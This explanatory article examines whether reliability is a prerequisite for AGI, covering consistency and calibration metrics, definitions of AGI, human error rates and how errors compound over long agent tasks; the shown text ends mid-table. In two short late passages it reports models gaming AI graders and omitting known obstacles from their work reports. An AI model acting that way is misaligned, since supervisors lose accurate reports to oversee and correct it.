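# Reliability as a prerequisite for artificial general intelligence: what is needed and what experts expect

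## What reliability and general intelligence mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and several AI companies say they intend to build one. A system is reliable to the extent that it consistently does what it is able to do across repeated runs, under changed conditions and over long tasks, and that people can foresee and limit its failures. Many researchers argue that a system cannot count as generally intelligent until it fails about as rarely as a competent person does, and that current systems are far from this. Others expect models to become reliable on their own as they become more capable. The two groups disagree partly about facts and partly because both terms have several meanings.

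### One agent, two ways to fail

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, to finish a task. Its success rate, also called accuracy, is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that solves 90 of 100 tasks has a success rate of 90%. Developers usually publish only this number.

Two very different agents can both average 90% on a set of 100 tasks. The first solves the same 90 tasks every time and fails the same ten. The second has a 10% chance of failing any task, so a different ten or so go wrong in each trial. If each agent runs every task five times, the first gets 90 tasks right on all five runs and ten wrong on all five. The second gets any given task right all five times with a probability of 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so roughly 41 of the 100 tasks go wrong at least once and hardly any go wrong every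 time.

If the same ten tasks always fail, the company's staff can find them, give them to a person and perhaps repair the cause. If failures are random, staff must either check every result or accept that about one in ten is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable when it works alone.

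### The parts of reliability

People who need very high success rates count them in nines. A rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each further nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, so going from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures by the same proportion as going from 90% to 99%, although the change looks tiny on a chart of percentages. Nines measure only how often a system fails. Reliability also depends on when it fails, whether anyone can see the failure coming, and how much damage follows.

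*Consistency* means getting the same outcome when the same task is run again under the same conditions. If an airline's refund agent receives an identical request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice, it is inconsistent, and two customers with the same ticket may get different decisions. Consistency doesn't guarantee quality, because an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, as is the agent with the ten fixed failures.

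*Robustness* means that performance holds up when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter. For example, a robust agent copes when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", when a database returns its columns in a new order, or when a search service times out.

*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an agent reviews code and reports 90% confidence in findings that prove correct 55% of the time, a team that automatically blocks changes based on those findings will block a lot of good work. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues, who define twelve metrics for the parts of reliability, therefore measure separately whether confidence is higher on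 successes than on failures.

*Severity* is how much harm a failure causes. Two file-management agents may both succeed 80% of the time, yet differ in the severity of their failures. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to correct, while the other permanently deletes documents from a shared drive.

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and rail already handle these properties separately. In aviation, flight-critical software must execute deterministically, which is a consistency requirement. Manufacturers test robustness by exposing equipment to extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. Certification rules also rank failures from minor to catastrophic and set the strictest probability limit for the most serious. For catastrophic failures, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues.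 A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to accumulate that many hours, so nobody can demonstrate the target by test flights alone. Minor failures, such as a reading lamp going out, may happen far more often, so an overall success rate that combined them with catastrophic failures would be of little use to a passenger.

Reliability engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply this definition to AI and hold that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. In their view, average benchmark accuracy measures capability but doesn't establish reliability. Under their approach, an agent behaves reliably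 when it notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a human. Reaching the right answer through invalid reasoning counts as a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet apply the engineers' formula to AI agents. The formula requires an agreed definition of failure, but people don't agree on whether an agent has failed if it reaches the correct result in a way its instructions forbid. It also requires a known mix of demands, but an agent may encounter any web page or request, and operating conditions drift as software, data and users change. They offer their metrics as a working substitute until the formula's requirements can be met. The disagreement is about what engineers can do now, not about the goal. Calling an AI agent "99.9% reliable" therefore means little without specifying the tasks, the conditions and the definition of failure.

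### What the definitions of AGI ask for

The term AGI predates today's AI companies. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, quotes a 1997 definition from the field of international security. Under that definition, AGI would be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs human intelligence. "Usable" implies some reliability, but how much depends on the operation.

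The best-known company definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition gives no error rate, but two of its words bear on reliability. "Autonomous" means that no person stands by to catch mistakes, and errors count against "outperform" wherever the quality of the work depends on avoiding them. "Most" weakens the requirement, since a developer could leave out the work that tolerates the fewest failures. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging" (comparable to an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person), so how reliable AGI must be depends on the level.

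Surveys of researchers commonly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports a survey from October 2023, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. This standard is very demanding because "every task" includes surgery and other work in which people rarely make serious mistakes, and "unaided" rules out a human checker. The survey's instructions included "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine surgeon would count once someone could build it, even if no hospital would let it operate. Small changes in wording matter, since the same survey also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do all occupations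 rather than all tasks, and the combined forecast was more than sixty years later than for HLMI, although the two descriptions are nearly the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, uses a more quantitative definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The two 90s refer to the professional's rank and the share of tasks covered, not to a success rate. On the covered tasks, the system has to beat a very good practitioner, so it must make few errors where such people make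 few. It may fail completely on the remaining tenth, which could include the tasks where mistakes are most serious. The cost limit also restricts how far a developer can improve reliability by running the same task many times and comparing the answers, since each run adds to the cost.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to the economy, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of mental tests, and gives each of ten broad abilities 10% of a total score. The score covers reliability mainly through hallucination, the confident output of false information. Avoiding hallucination is worth 4% of the total. To earn those points, a system must hallucinate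 on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without searching the web. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on this part.

Under this scoring, a system could hallucinate freely and still reach 96%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can conceal a crippling failure, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same theory but treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, so that strength in one does not simply make up for collapse in another. Even this measure might not expose hallucination if it uses only the ten broad domain scores, because hallucination is scored in the same domain as fluency of recall, for which GPT-5 earned four of six points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the choice of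 weights and pass marks from the underlying theory, which psychologists did not develop to judge AI, and argues that anyone who certifies a system as AGI should disclose those choices.

### How far the definition decides the matter

The agent that fails at random on one attempt in ten would not be HLMI even if it performed at this level on every kind of desk work, because people do many tasks with far fewer failures. It would also miss the Forecasting Research Institute's standard in any occupation where strong professionals fail less than one time in ten on more than a tenth of their tasks. Whether it would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter is arguable, and depends on how much valuable work already contains errors at that rate and on whether speed and price count towards outperforming someone.

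On the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues list, the agent would clear the 86% pass mark for logical deduction and just meet the 90% mark for planning. It would miss the marks for hallucination and for transcribing clear speech, where fewer than 5.83% of words may be wrong. Most of the pass marks are about 90%, or one nine, because they are based on how well an educated person does on a test, so a system with a perfect score might still be much too unreliable to run a payroll.

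Whether reliability is a prerequisite for AGI therefore depends partly on the definition of AGI, and partly on how one interprets words such as "better" and "outperform" within it. Suppose a system makes fewer mistakes than a human bookkeeper and works faster, but deletes a client's records once in ten thousand jobs. It outperforms the bookkeeper on average quality but may not when judged on its worst failures. None of the definitions above specifies how to weigh these two measures.

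### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"AGI needs reliability" can mean that reliability is part of the definition of AGI. Anyone who accepts the HLMI definition already accepts this. No experiment could overturn it, though experiments can test whether a particular system meets the definition.

Calling reliability a prerequisite can also mean that nobody will be able to build AGI without first making systems reliable. This engineering claim could be false even if AGI must be reliable by definition. Developers might use error-prone models to design better ones, with people or automatic tests catching the mistakes, and reach reliability only at the end. Hendrycks and colleagues name hallucination among the barriers to AGI, but their scoring makes that true by definition, since no system can reach 100% without the 4% given for avoiding hallucination. They also compare a mind to an engine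 held back by its weakest part, which is closer to an engineering argument because it implies that a faulty ability impairs the others that depend on it.

The remaining meaning is economic. On this reading, AI will not transform work until it is reliable, whatever we call it. Rabanser and colleagues defend a version of this claim. They regard reliability as a hard prerequisite for deploying a system that acts with no person checking. Where a person reviews the output, they think moderate reliability may be enough, and they point to coding assistants, which spread widely despite their errors. General intelligence and large economic effects can each exist without the other. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the iPhone, which earns billions without being intelligent, and they reserve a separate name, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people.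 By their definition, a laboratory could have AGI that no bank would allow to move money. The evidence for the economic claim has to come from workplaces, and it should cover what people delegate, how much they still check, and what they lose when the system fails.

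## The argument that general intelligence requires reliability

Some definitions of AGI include reliability outright. Others, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, mention only the work a system can do, and there the claim that AGI needs reliability requires an argument. It usually takes this form:

1. An AI system is generally intelligent only if it can take over nearly all the cognitive work that people do.
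2. In much of that work, competent people rarely make serious mistakes, and employers and customers depend on this.
3. A system that fails much more often than those people can do such work only if somebody catches its mistakes.
4. If people have to catch its mistakes, they are still doing part of the work, so the system has not taken it over.
5. Today's systems fail much more often than competent people.

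If all five statements hold, today's systems are not generally intelligent, and no later system will be until it fails about as rarely as a competent person. The first statement is a choice of definition. The claims about how often people and machines fail are empirical, and we can settle them by measuring error rates.

The argument goes too far when it treats catching mistakes as doing the work. A partner in an accountancy firm who spends five minutes reviewing a report has not written it. The argument's strength depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work, and on whether a person has to check at all, since a computer program can sometimes catch the mistakes.

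### By definition, by hiring and by autonomy

The shortest version of the argument defines AGI as at least as reliable as people. If people do a task correctly 99.999% of the time, an AGI must do so at least as often. That figure is illustrative, and it sets a very high standard. At that rate, a clerk who handled one case every ten minutes, eight hours a day, would make one mistake in about 2,100 working days, or nearly nine years. This version gives no reason to prefer its strict definition, so anyone who defines AGI more loosely can ignore it.

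In a second version of the argument, the test is whether anyone would hire the system. In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, why useful agents would take a decade to build. Karpathy suggested thinking of an agent as an employee or an intern, and asking when an employer would rather give work to Claude or Codex, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, than to a member of staff. He said employers could not yet do so because the agents "just don't work". The shortcomings he listed were too little intelligence, weak handling of media other than text, poor use of computers and a lack of continual learning, so a user cannot tell an agent something once and expect it to remember.

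Most items on that list are abilities that agents lack, rather than tasks they can do but often get wrong. The hiring test therefore supports the reliability requirement only indirectly, in that few firms would keep an accountant who could do every part of the job but got one tax return in ten wrong. The lack of continual learning connects the two problems, because it is a missing ability that can cause repeated errors. If an intern books an expense to the wrong account, a manager can explain the mistake and the intern will probably stop making it. A model that cannot learn after training may repeat it every month unless someone writes the correction into its instructions. Employers can forgive more errors in a beginner who improves than in a system that doesn't. Karpathy, who has called the slow gain of each additional nine of reliability a "march of nines", based his estimate of a decade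 on intuition from about 15 years in the field.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent has to be more reliable when no person reviews its work. If an agent gets ten cases in every hundred wrong and its reviewer misses one mistake in ten, only one wrong case in a hundred gets through. The agent and reviewer together are then 99% reliable, although the agent alone is only 90% reliable. If the company removes the reviewer, harmful failures rise tenfold without any change in the agent. To match the earlier result without a reviewer, developers have to cut the system's own failure rate to a tenth.

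People who doubt that AGI is near make these arguments most often, but some of the people building it accept the conclusion. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in a January 2025 interview that an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*). Later that year he said, according to Firstpost, that more data and computing power would not be enough to fix the inconsistency because abilities in reasoning, planning and memory were still missing. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he named "inconsistency across tasks" as a major flaw of current systems (Das, *Modern systems good but inconsistent*).

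Hassabis calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence", a term that covers gaps in ability as well as failures of reliability. Weak chess play, one of his examples, is a gap in ability, since a model that always plays badly is consistent. His best-known example does concern reliability, because it is a failure of robustness. Models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary mathematics wrong "if you pose the question in a certain way", as Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* quotes him.

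Hassabis evidently thinks laboratories can fix the problem fairly soon. In February he said that it had to be solved before AGI, which he put five to eight years away (Observer, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). By October he expected AGI in two to three years, according to a Chinese article on his interview with the *Wall Street Journal* (程, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, shares Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, but does not expect one this decade (*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026).

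### How often competent people fail

Asked in New Delhi whether people are jagged too, Hassabis replied, "Humans are not jagged in that way," and added that an expert does not make mistakes on trivial problems. However, Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook of human reliability analysis, written for nuclear power plants, estimates that trained operators do sometimes slip at routine steps. They skip about one item in 1,000 in a short written procedure with boxes to tick, and about one in 100 in a long procedure without boxes. A colleague who checks routine work against written materials misses an error about one time in ten. These estimates rely heavily on expert judgement and have wide margins of uncertainty, but they put human reliability on a single routine step at roughly 99% to 99.9%, well short of 99.999%.

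Experts fail far more often on difficult questions. Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists wrote to be hard for AI models, has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Skilled people may therefore fail at one hard question in ten and at one checklist item in a thousand. Human error rates depend on the task, so a comparison with an AI system has to name the task.

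The case against current systems is strongest on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a Google DeepMind test of 544 elementary questions in text and images. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on single attempts, and they could solve every family on at least some attempts. When a family counted only if the model got every variant right on every run, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%.

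Two features of the test's design make the models look less reliable than they would in ordinary use. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the test over-represents known weak points. They also chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a much weaker condition than completing four variants on every run, and a tired person would also make mistakes on tasks such as counting mugs. The test shows that the best models of 2026 still fail some elementary questions that they are able to answer. It supports the claim that people fail less often at such tasks, but does not by itself measure the difference.

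### Dependable organisations with fallible members

People also make mistakes, so general intelligence cannot require perfection, and careful versions of the argument require only a failure rate close to a competent person's. A more serious objection is that hospitals, banks and airlines achieve dependable results with fallible staff by dividing the work, keeping records, and having people check each other's work. Developers could do the same with AI models, so no single model would need to be as reliable as a person.

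This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every component of an AGI must be reliable, but it leaves the requirement in place for the system as a whole. If a hundred error-prone models and a set of checks together fail as rarely as a good accounts department, the combined system is reliable, and that system is what would count as the AGI.

Whether the combination works depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Swain and Guttmann's handbook describes this as dependence between people. Suppose an operator overlooks a closed valve, and the colleague who checks misses one valve in 100 on average. If the two are independent, the colleague has a 1% chance of missing this one. Under what the handbook calls high dependence, for example when the colleague tends to trust the operator's judgement, the chance rises to just over 50%. The same limit applies to retrying and voting among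 AI models. Copies of one model have identical training and may all misread the same picture, so a second copy can add much less protection than a second person with a different background.

Good staff also notice when they are out of their depth and ask for help. Rabanser and colleagues found that models often fail to identify the cases they are likely to get right, which makes it harder to choose which cases to send to a checker. Organisations can compensate by checking every case, but then they also pay to check the many that were right.

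### Whether reliability comes with capability

Another objection accepts that general intelligence requires reliability but denies that reliability deserves separate attention, because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. They compare it to a classifier that makes no errors and so cannot make more errors about one social group than another. But they reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

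Their own measure of consistency suggests the reply is slightly too strong. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with average success rate a gets its lowest possible score, (2a − 1)², when it is equally likely to fail at every task, because concentrating the failures in a few tasks can only raise the average score.

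| Average success rate | Lowest possible consistency score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

A highly accurate system must therefore also be highly consistent, even if it is not perfect. This holds only for the tasks and conditions in which its accuracy was measured, and its remaining failures could still be severe.

*Humanity's First Exam* contains evidence for both sides. Its strict scoring counts a family of questions as correct only if the model gets it right on every run and variant. The five best models did far better by this measure than the weakest, which got only 18.6% of families right, though even the weaker models could solve nearly all the families on some attempt. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* adds that leading models made significant progress on the test in six months. Reliability on easy questions therefore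 seems to improve as models get better. However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning time, a standard way to improve a model's results, helped much less there than on text and symbols.

Models can become harder to depend on as they become more capable. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published in November 2026, the commentator Zvi wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it matches the user's intent. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because it consists of one writer's impressions and a digest of users' reactions, but it illustrates how a model could improve on benchmarks without becoming better at a job.

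### Work that is cheap to check

An error does little harm if someone easily catches it before it takes effect. A system that proved a theorem on one attempt in a hundred would still be valuable if attempts used few resources and a program could reject the ninety-nine failures. On this view, less work needs a reliable worker than the argument implies.

Mathematics offers the best test so far. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took on average the equivalent of about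 three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. A faulty step fails the check, so nobody needs to know how often the model is wrong to assess those proofs.

OpenAI warned that proofs without a Lean version might contain errors, and within 24 hours it withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. After a day, OpenAI had therefore withdrawn or revised 17 manuscripts, a little over 2% of the total, but this figure doesn't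 estimate how many are wrong. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

The 4,000 problems also do not provide a success rate. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the collection could omit a correct answer to a minor question but include a mistaken proof of a famous conjecture.

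The effort needed to check a proof depends on its form. For an earlier claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the argument and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint, so checking added about a fifth to the time. A manuscript in ordinary prose can take a specialist far more effort to check. 24 Канал's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article in *The Conversation*, whose author describes a senior colleague trying to read the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. The colleague found it so obscure that he would have rejected it at once as a referee. The author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about one of the headline results, and its output described the result as a serious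 hallucination. That output does not prove the result false, and a non-specialist has no easy way to decide between the two contradictory AI outputs.

A Lean check confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in the formal language. Mathematicians still have to judge whether those statements express the intended theorem and whether the theorem matters.

Few jobs have a checker as dependable as Lean. Programmers can run tests, which catch some mistakes, but a doctor choosing a treatment or a manager choosing whom to promote may not learn for years whether the decision was right, and often cannot undo it. An unreliable system can still be very valuable for work that is easy to check, so the objection weakens the claim that AI will have little economic effect until it is reliable. But such a system would still not qualify as general intelligence under a definition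 that covers nearly all cognitive work, because so much of that work is hard to check.

### Whether an unreliable system could automate AI research

The same reasoning applies to AI research, with larger consequences. If an error-prone system could do most of the work of improving AI models, it might produce a reliable successor.

Parts of AI research suit such a system. Researchers can check whether a training program runs and whether a change to a model raises its test score. A failed small experiment uses up computing time and usually harms nobody, so a laboratory could let a system try a thousand ideas and keep the ten that helped. But a laboratory cannot afford to repeat a large training run hundreds of times to find out whether a suggestion was good.

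Measuring reliability also takes many trials. If a system proposes a change meant to bring a model's failure rate below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that it worked. For one in 10,000, the number rises to about 30,000. Running that many trials is feasible for short questions with known answers, but not for tasks that take hours and need an expert to grade them. An automated researcher would probably make the fastest progress on the kinds of reliability that are easiest to test, which may not be the ones employers need.

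Supervisors also need honest reports of what went wrong. According to passages of OpenAI's system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework. GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the card. If a research agent omits a failed control experiment, its supervisor may keep a change that does not help, and later experiments will build on it.

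The route is still possible despite these difficulties. People already do science with unreliable hypotheses by filtering them through experiment. An unreliable system could plausibly speed up AI research a great deal while people and automatic tests filter out its bad ideas. But it could make itself reliable only if those tests measure reliability well enough to distinguish real improvements from changes that only raise scores.

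## How small error rates add up over long tasks

A failure rate that hardly matters on a single question can ruin a long task, because a long task gives a system many chances to fail. Suppose a task has n steps and any wrong step spoils the result. If a system gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

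To finish a 1,000-step task with 99% probability, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.999% on each step (the thousandth root of 0.99).

### Why one more nine means tasks ten times as long

The same formula gives the longest task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. Solving pⁿ = s for n gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. At the same 50% success rate, the task can be 693 steps long with 99.9% accuracy and about 6,900 with 99.99%. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is very close to the negative of the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the longest achievable task about ten times as long, whatever success rate the user requires.

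Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from this. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can finish ten times longer, even though scores on short questions rise so little that progress might seem to have nearly stopped. The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the model never corrects a mistake, so they also tested how real models behave.

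One experiment tested whether models can carry out a plan, without also testing whether they can make one. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy per turn must therefore have fallen as the task went on, and the measurements confirmed this.

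To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the record was entirely correct, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters mostly avoided this decline. But the models, including the largest, made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers. This is probably because language models are trained to continue a text plausibly, and a text full of mistakes plausibly continues with more of them.

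The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting old turns also helped models that do not reason first. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, because rechecking used up their context window and introduced new arithmetic errors.

In a further test, Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the simple formula held, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and Gemini's about 99.8%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in length. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificially simple. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not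 sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### LeCun's argument that errors compound

The best-known pessimistic argument from the formula applies it to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model outputs one at a time. In a lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, let e stand for the probability that any new token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If e were one in 1,000, a model would get 37% of 1,000-token answers right and fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers. LeCun concluded on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that his slides for a seminar at New York University include the qualification "assuming independence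 of errors".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, replies that the algebra is right but that its assumptions may not describe the systems people use. A coding agent can write a faulty line, see a test fail and rewrite the line, so the finished program can be correct even if many tokens along the way were wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found signs of such recovery. Based on a sample of failed runs, it concluded that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes, whereas they had previously tended to repeat unsuccessful actions.

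A defender of LeCun can answer that e counts only the errors from which the model never recovers. That makes the argument harder to refute but much weaker, because e might then be tiny and could vary from token to token. If e varies, the chance of a correct answer is (1−e₁)(1−e₂)(1−e₃) and so on, where each e is the chance of a fatal error at that token given no earlier one. This product is at least one minus the sum of the error probabilities. If they add up to 10% over a whole answer, the answer is correct at least 90% of the time, however long it is. LeCun's conclusion therefore requires the risk to keep accumulating at a roughly steady rate as the answer grows.

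Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors do not compound with every token, because only a few tokens in an answer involve a decision that matters. If a 2,000-token answer contains ten such decisions and the model gets each right 99% of the time, the answer is correct about 90% of the time. Extra sentences that involve no new decision do not lower that figure. The argument works less well for long projects than for wordy answers, because a long task with many real decisions would still be risky.

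Errors can also build up faster than a constant error rate per step predicts. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses a multiplication test in which a model solved 59% of three-digit problems but only 4% of four-digit problems. For the same rate to explain both results, the four-digit problems would need about six times as many steps, yet the number of digit-by-digit products rises only from 9 to 16. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small inaccuracies inside the model accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, though not all.

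### Ord's half-life for AI agents

Most real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so it is hard to choose n. METR measures a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that success falls as tasks get longer because an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time rather than the agent's running time.

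Under this constant failure rate model, an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This amount, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If the half-life is T, the agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T). The longest task it can complete with a required success rate q therefore has length t = T × log₂(1/q).

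The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693. An agent with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks could do 19-minute tasks with an 80% success rate, 52-second tasks with 99% and five-second tasks with 99.9%.

Ord also used the model to estimate how long higher reliability would take to reach. METR had found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Each extra nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, and a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so Ord estimated that each additional nine would arrive about two years after the last. If horizons doubled every four months, the wait would be about 13 months.

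The model is appealing because it needs only one number per agent and roughly fitted METR's data. It also suggested that agents fail at long tasks because they recover poorly from mistakes and the tasks consist of many subtasks, any one of which can make the whole task fail. But Ord noticed that people didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At twelve hours, which is eight times as long, a constant failure rate implies a success rate of about 0.4%, but theirs was still above 20%. People might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the data might mix stronger and weaker workers, in which case the results on long tasks would mainly reflect the stronger ones.

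### Whether the failure rate stays constant

The 80% horizons gave an early reason to doubt the constant-rate model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across AI models, however, METR's paper reported 80% horizons that were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, while the constant-rate model predicts about a third.

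In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, which adds a number, k, to describe how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

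If an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, its chance of success on tasks longer than its 50% horizon is higher than the constant-rate model predicts. On a task four times as long as the horizon, the constant-rate model gives a 6% chance of success, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 20%. The two curves cross at the horizon, so on shorter tasks the Weibull curve gives the lower chance of success. The table applies both to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

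| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
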